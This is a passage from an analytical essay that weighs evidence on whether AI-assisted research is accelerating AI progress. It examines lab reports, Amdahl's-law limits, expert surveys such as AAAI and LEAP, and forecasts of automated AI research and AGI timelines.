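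This comes closer to recursion than the other experiments because the same model does the tasks, improves the instructions, and records what worked so that later rounds of improvement can go better. A starting score and a final score can't show whether later rounds do go better, because they give only one gain and calculating r requires at least two.

The system's model and harness never change, so the loop can only help the model use abilities it already has, much as the self-training experiments did. The loop also depends on outside information from the documents and from feedback on training tasks. Zhu and colleagues intend to use the store later as a source of training data for the model. That would connect this loop to the synthetic-data loop and be a much better test of recursive self-improvement.

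### Algorithms, Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Since training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's speed-up, better algorithms and data probably do. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had been the main source of capability growth in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is less than ten times what DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro.

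Kaplan's point matters for the loop because AI can speed up the search for algorithms but, at least for now, can't speed up the building of chip factories. Suppose algorithms supplied a share *a* of past progress, and AI makes algorithmic progress *m* times as fast while compute grows as before. Total progress then speeds up by a factor of *am* + 1 − *a*. To double the rate of progress, *m* has to be 3 if *a* is 50%, but only 2.25 if *a* is 80%.

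But algorithmic progress includes anything that gets more ability out of the same training compute, which can include distillation and better synthetic data. If a developer trains a model partly on the output of a larger one that it never releases, the smaller model will look very efficient unless someone also counts the larger model's compute. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which supports Tadepalli's emphasis on experiments.

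In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment.

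AI writes most of the code at both companies, but Anthropic seems to have doubled its pace while the other company reports no change. The share of code that AI writes therefore doesn't reliably show how much faster research is going. Anthropic might use its models better, or the two companies' indexes might measure different things. Part of the difference could come from Anthropic's slow start, since the acceleration falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models.

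A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, whom The News International describes as Google DeepMind's chief, said that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains. The two statements could both be true. If good ideas are getting harder to find, a growing contribution from AI could be offsetting the slowdown and keeping the trend steady. But Kavukcuoglu made his claim in an interview without the kind of measurements in the October report, so the report deserves more weight until the company publishes newer figures.

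OpenAI tracks its own position with an RSI Index but has not disclosed what goes into it, so a rise in the index could mean that models write more of OpenAI's code or that OpenAI's models are improving faster. Google DeepMind's experience shows that models can write more of a laboratory's code without the laboratory's models improving faster.

### Lossy self-improvement

Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to AI development, but expects progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect. He calls this "lossy self-improvement" because friction undermines the conditions that recursive self-improvement needs. He writes that loss and repetition increase as a laboratory puts more agents and compute on a problem.

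The first friction Lambert discusses is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project, for example, lets agents run experiments on chips to lower a model's loss on a test set. Agents do this well because there is one number to improve, but a lower loss doesn't always make a model more useful to people. Lambert says that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance without damaging the model elsewhere. The best researchers are good at making many ideas work together, which he thinks is a very different skill from optimising one metric.

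He also borrows the "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Allen's evidence was that patents per thousand people peaked in the second half of the 19th century. That is weak evidence about AI research, because laboratories can now add millions of hours of work by AI agents, which the inventors in the patent data could not do.

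Anthropic describes a similar problem in its own work, where engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it, making review a bottleneck. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

| Share of the work AI speeds up | How much faster that part gets | Whole job |
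|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10× | 3.6× |
| 80% | 100× | 4.8× |
| 80% | without limit | 5× |
| 95% | 10× | 6.9× |

When AI does 80% of the work, making it ten times faster at that part raises the speed of the whole job by 2.6 times its original speed, and going from ten to a hundred times faster adds only another 1.2. So r is below a half, even though the AI got ten times faster at its part each time. Raising the AI's share of the work from 80% to 95% speeds up the job far more than any improvement within the 80%. Lambert and the optimists therefore disagree largely about whether AI keeps taking over new parts of the job.

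Anthropic argues that research taste might be one more ability that models lack for a time and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. The rise from 51% to 64% on the next-step test gives this some support, but the 20% on the researchers' good decisions shows that models still had much to improve. Anthropic adds that each person can direct far more work than before, even if Claude never acquires good taste. That is true, but Amdahl's law suggests it leads to a large one-off gain rather than compounding growth.

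METR's study, published almost eight months after Lambert's essay, is the most important new evidence in this dispute. METR didn't find significant bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns, and concluded that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says this confirms what the laboratories had been saying for some time. But Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, among other material, so outsiders can't check the part of the study that bears most directly on Lambert's argument.

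The published evidence can't distinguish a one-time boost from an accelerating loop. If each year counts as a round, the latest round brought about 1.9 times the progress of an earlier one, so r was about 1.9. This is the first value above 1 for a whole laboratory's progress on a broad set of tests, and it counts against Lambert's straight line. But it is a single ratio, and the loop wasn't closed, since Anthropic's staff and chip supply also affect the result. If coding agents gave Anthropic only a lasting twofold boost, the index would show a straight line that bends once in late 2025 and then stays straight. An accelerating loop would look almost the same in its first year. Another year of data would distinguish the two if METR could also see how much experiment compute had grown.

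### Whether automated research could find a new paradigm

LeCun, Sutskever and Sutton all think that today's methods lack an ingredient. If they are right, the loop helps reach human parity only if AI researchers can find that ingredient. Anthropic answers that Claude excels at the routine work that produces most of the progress between such discoveries. This is a good argument that AI can speed up ordinary progress, but a much weaker argument that it can reach human parity if ordinary progress leads to a plateau.

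Still, the search for a new idea may be easier to automate than it sounds. A company with 100,000 chips, about as many as OpenAI used to train Astra, could run more than 1,500 experiments at once, each the size of the first Transformer experiments. Models can already write the code for such experiments, and a small training run gives a quick, objective score.

The difficulty is in scoring research ideas. A proof checker settles whether a proof is correct, but a small experiment gives only limited evidence of how an idea will work at full scale. The method that Claude's agents found for weak-to-strong training scored 97% and then failed to transfer cleanly to larger models. A system that tests thousands of architectures will find many that do well at small scale by luck or for reasons that don't hold at larger scale, and someone has to choose which few deserve a training run that costs hundreds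 of millions of dollars. Models are weakest at this kind of choice, and the full-size training runs that would verify it are too expensive to do more than a few times a year.

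## Expert surveys and forecasts

Nobody can yet measure how far today's methods will go, so people often cite surveys of AI researchers. The most quoted figure comes from a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), one of the field's main scientific societies. In a poll of the AAAI community, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

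### The AAAI survey

The survey had 475 respondents. About 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. They volunteered and chose which themes to answer questions on. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI, the study of agents with bodies that act in the physical world. If the share who answered the AGI questions was in that range, the 76% is based on about 150 to 260 people. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of 5 to 7 points, so the majority would be clear.

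But volunteers aren't a random sample, and many of them were judging whether AI needs what they study. Among those who answered the questions on embodied AI, 74% said it was relevant to their research, and 75% agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI. AAAI warns about this self-selection. The date also matters, because the panel behind the report worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when models that reason at length were new.

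The question is also narrower than the claim people use it to dispute. It asked about "scaling up" "current" approaches, which meant making the systems of early 2025 bigger. LeCun, Sutskever and Sutton could all have answered "very unlikely", yet all three are working on large neural networks. Developers have also gone beyond scaling by adding reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning, which a respondent could reasonably have left out of "current approaches". The 76% is therefore evidence about scaling those approaches, and much weaker evidence about deep learning in general.

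Journalists often missed this distinction. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* turned the question into one about large language models. Brodsky wrote in *Beyond big models*, an article for IBM, that most of the researchers believe deep learning alone isn't enough. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reported that the vast majority said neural networks alone would not suffice. That is probably a loose account of a separate AAAI question, in which 61.8% of respondents said human-level reasoning would require at least half symbolic techniques, which work with explicit rules and logic. It is hard to say what half would mean. For example, GPT-6 Astra wrote its own programs to solve the ARC-AGI-3 games, and a respondent could count those programs as symbolic or as the output of a neural network.

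### Later panels

Since the AAAI survey, agents have become far better at the Remote Labor Index, and a mathematician working with Claude has proved the Riemann hypothesis. Some respondents would probably answer differently now, but these advances don't refute the 76%, because no system yet meets the stricter definitions of AGI and part of the gain came from new ingredients. AAAI returned to the subject in December 2025 with a video discussion among members of the report's team (AIhub, *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research*, 2025). No later survey seems to have repeated the question.

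The nearest equivalent from 2026 is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters, who are people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a round held in April and May. It defined AGI as a commercial system that does two things:

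- It outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.
- It costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Panellists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. If it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so "AGI by 2050" overstates the panel's confidence. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

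This is a much higher bar than human parity, since AI must beat the top tenth of professionals and falling short in one occupation is enough to fail. LEAP also did not cover which methods would lead to AGI, so a panellist who expects AGI in 2050 might think that today's methods will get there slowly or that two new ideas are needed first.

### Forecasts of different events

In the best-known forecast about self-improvement, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a chance of about 60% or more that, by the end of 2028, a frontier model will be able to train its own successor without people (*Automating AI Research*, 2026). He gives 30% for the end of 2027. Axios described the event as a model "fully training its successor", which is a slightly stronger claim than that a model could plausibly do so. Neither version requires the successor to be a bigger improvement than the model before it, so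 Clark could be right even if r, the ratio of successive gains, is well below 1.

Clark's evidence is mostly benchmark results. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published papers, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. PostTrainBench, in which agents fine-tune open models with up to 4 billion parameters to do better on a given benchmark, is closer to the event he is forecasting. By April 2026 the best agents scored 25% to 28%, against 51% for the versions fine-tuned by the models' human developers. Agents therefore scored about half as high as experts at one stage of training, and on small models.

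Clark accepts that AI can't yet invent radical new ideas, but he thinks engineering may be enough for it to advance itself. He says that if the event he forecasts hasn't happened by the end of 2028, the current paradigm probably has a fundamental deficiency that people will have to fix. His forecast is less one-sided than it looks because it leaves up to a 40% chance of discovering such a deficiency.

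Other forecasters give different dates for similar events. According to Dwarkesh Patel, Ryan Greenblatt's median year for the automation of AI research is 2031. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the last parts of the job will be as easy to automate as the first. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, though this is a target rather than a forecast.

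Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has estimated that AGI, by which he means a system with all the cognitive abilities people have, is about five years away. LeCun expects it to take longer because he thinks language models can't reach AGI and world models still need years of research.

In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot survey on the speed of AI progress. Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that a two-year period before 2029 would bring as much growth in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computing power. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

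| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI respondents, by March 2025 | Scaling up current approaches yields AGI | 76% say unlikely or very unlikely |
| METR pilot, August 2025 | AI progress runs three times as fast for two years, before 2029 | 20% (experts), 8% (superforecasters) |
| Clark, May 2026 | A frontier model can train its successor alone | 30% by the end of 2027, 60% or more by the end of 2028 |
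| Greenblatt, 2026 | AI research is automated | Median 2031 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI beats top professionals at desk work | About 40% by 2050 |
| Hassabis | A system has all human cognitive abilities | About five years |

Most of these forecasts are compatible. A model could train its own successor in 2028, as Clark expects, and the successor's gains could then fade. AGI might still take until 2050 and need an idea that nobody had in 2025. Clark, the LEAP median and the AAAI majority would then all have been right.

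METR's pilot survey also asked participants to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. Under that assumption, the superforecasters raised their estimated chance of a threefold acceleration from 8% to 18%, but the experts' median barely moved, from 20% to 20.5%. The experts put the chance above 50% only if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. One person can shift the median of eight experts considerably, but the answers suggest that AI could beat people at research projects without removing the limits on research.

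### How past forecasts turned out

Forecasts of AI test scores have mostly been too low. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader of the post noted that this was only 5 of 15 problems, which makes the jump less reliable. But the institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks, including MMLU.

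The spring 2026 round went the same way. The median expert expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before it closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. (Huxiu's figure of 70 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, a later model, is so much lower that one of the two is probably wrong or comes from different tasks.)

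The experts' median date for an 8-hour horizon was 2030. Going from 3.1 hours to 8 takes about 1.4 doublings. By Clark's figures, the 50% horizon grew from 40 minutes in 2024 to about 12 hours in early 2026, which is more than four doublings in at most two years. At that pace, 1.4 doublings would take about eight months. The panel's date implies a sharp slowdown, although many panellists may have answered before they saw the Mythos result.

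The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, came about a year later. Spread evenly over the 15 years to 2040, the 60% amounts to about 4% a year, so the panel had in effect judged a solution this soon unlikely but not impossible. One such surprise is weak evidence, but the other misses were in the same direction.

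People who follow the field closely have made similar mistakes. Ajeya Cotra of METR published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. A month later, she found her software predictions much too conservative (Planned Obsolescence, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, 2026). In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt says he had expected time horizons on easily checked software tasks to be about 4 times longer than on METR's tasks, but now estimates about 20 times.

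Greenblatt also expected AI to speed up AI research only modestly. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), he estimated that at the start of April AI tools were making engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as productive, but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall speedup is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, and progress also depends on compute and data. His equation for software progress gives a similar result. Raising labour 1.6-fold speeds up software progress by a factor of 1.6^0.55, or about 1.3, and if software supplies 70% of all progress, overall progress is about 1.2 times as fast. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the AI Futures team, another group of forecasters, had a similar estimate for labour.

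Mowshowitz points out that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of at most 1.3 times this year and that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. In October, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before.

This miss is smaller than it looks, because METR's figure includes acceleration from every cause. METR's guess about AI's share implies that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is well outside Greenblatt's range. The 44% share that follows from Tadepalli's argument gives 2 ÷ 1.56, or 1.3, which is at the top of Greenblatt's range. Stronger models also arrived between April and October. Greenblatt was probably too cautious, but the size of his error depends on how the speedup from extra chips is attributed.

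Some forecasters have expected AI progress sooner than it came. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century. More recently, AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviewed a forecasting survey for 2025 with 413 entrants. Three of the project's staff came 10th, 16th and 41st, and all three did worst on questions about software or AI research benchmarks, where they overestimated progress. However, Mowshowitz judges that the speed-up METR measured is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, the project's well-known scenario of rapid self-improvement. Forecasters can therefore overestimate progress on a particular benchmark while underestimating the overall trend.

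### Company interests, rival programmes and slow updating

Clark's company sells the models whose progress he is forecasting, and a forecast of self-improving AI makes that company look more important. Investors are also funding the idea, and Clark mentions a start-up, Recursive Superintelligence, that raised $500 million to automate AI research. These financial interests are a reason to check what company staff say, but staff also see unreleased models and internal records. METR, an outside group, checked some of their claims, and its October study supported their statements that research was speeding up.

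Most AAAI respondents were academics, who can also have a stake in the answer. A researcher who has spent a career on symbolic reasoning or robotics has a professional interest in AI needing it. That doesn't make these researchers wrong, since they may have chosen their subjects because they saw a weakness in neural networks. The models' trouble with physical work gives the roboticists some support.

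Forecasters with less at stake may overcorrect for other people's enthusiasm. METR (2026) surveyed people on how much AI increases the value of their work, and respondents estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR thinks they may have had in mind its earlier finding that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. The same caution might explain why the acceleration METR later measured surprised its team.

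Panelists also revise their forecasts slowly. LEAP asked the same people in summer 2025 and again nine months later how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 means an impact comparable to electricity's. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and about three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer. Some of this stability may be reasonable, since a better score on a coding test is weak evidence of how quickly hospitals will change.

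Forecast dates for AGI show a similar pattern over a longer period. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date in surveys of researchers moved from 2061, in a survey published in 2018, to 2047, in the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). The review leaves open whether this shift reflects real evidence or an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years in the future. LEAP's 2026 forecast of 2050 is 24 years ahead, as 2047 was in 2023. The surveys define the event differently, so the match may be a coincidence, but if experts had been updating their forecasts in response to the past three years of progress, the distance should have shrunk.
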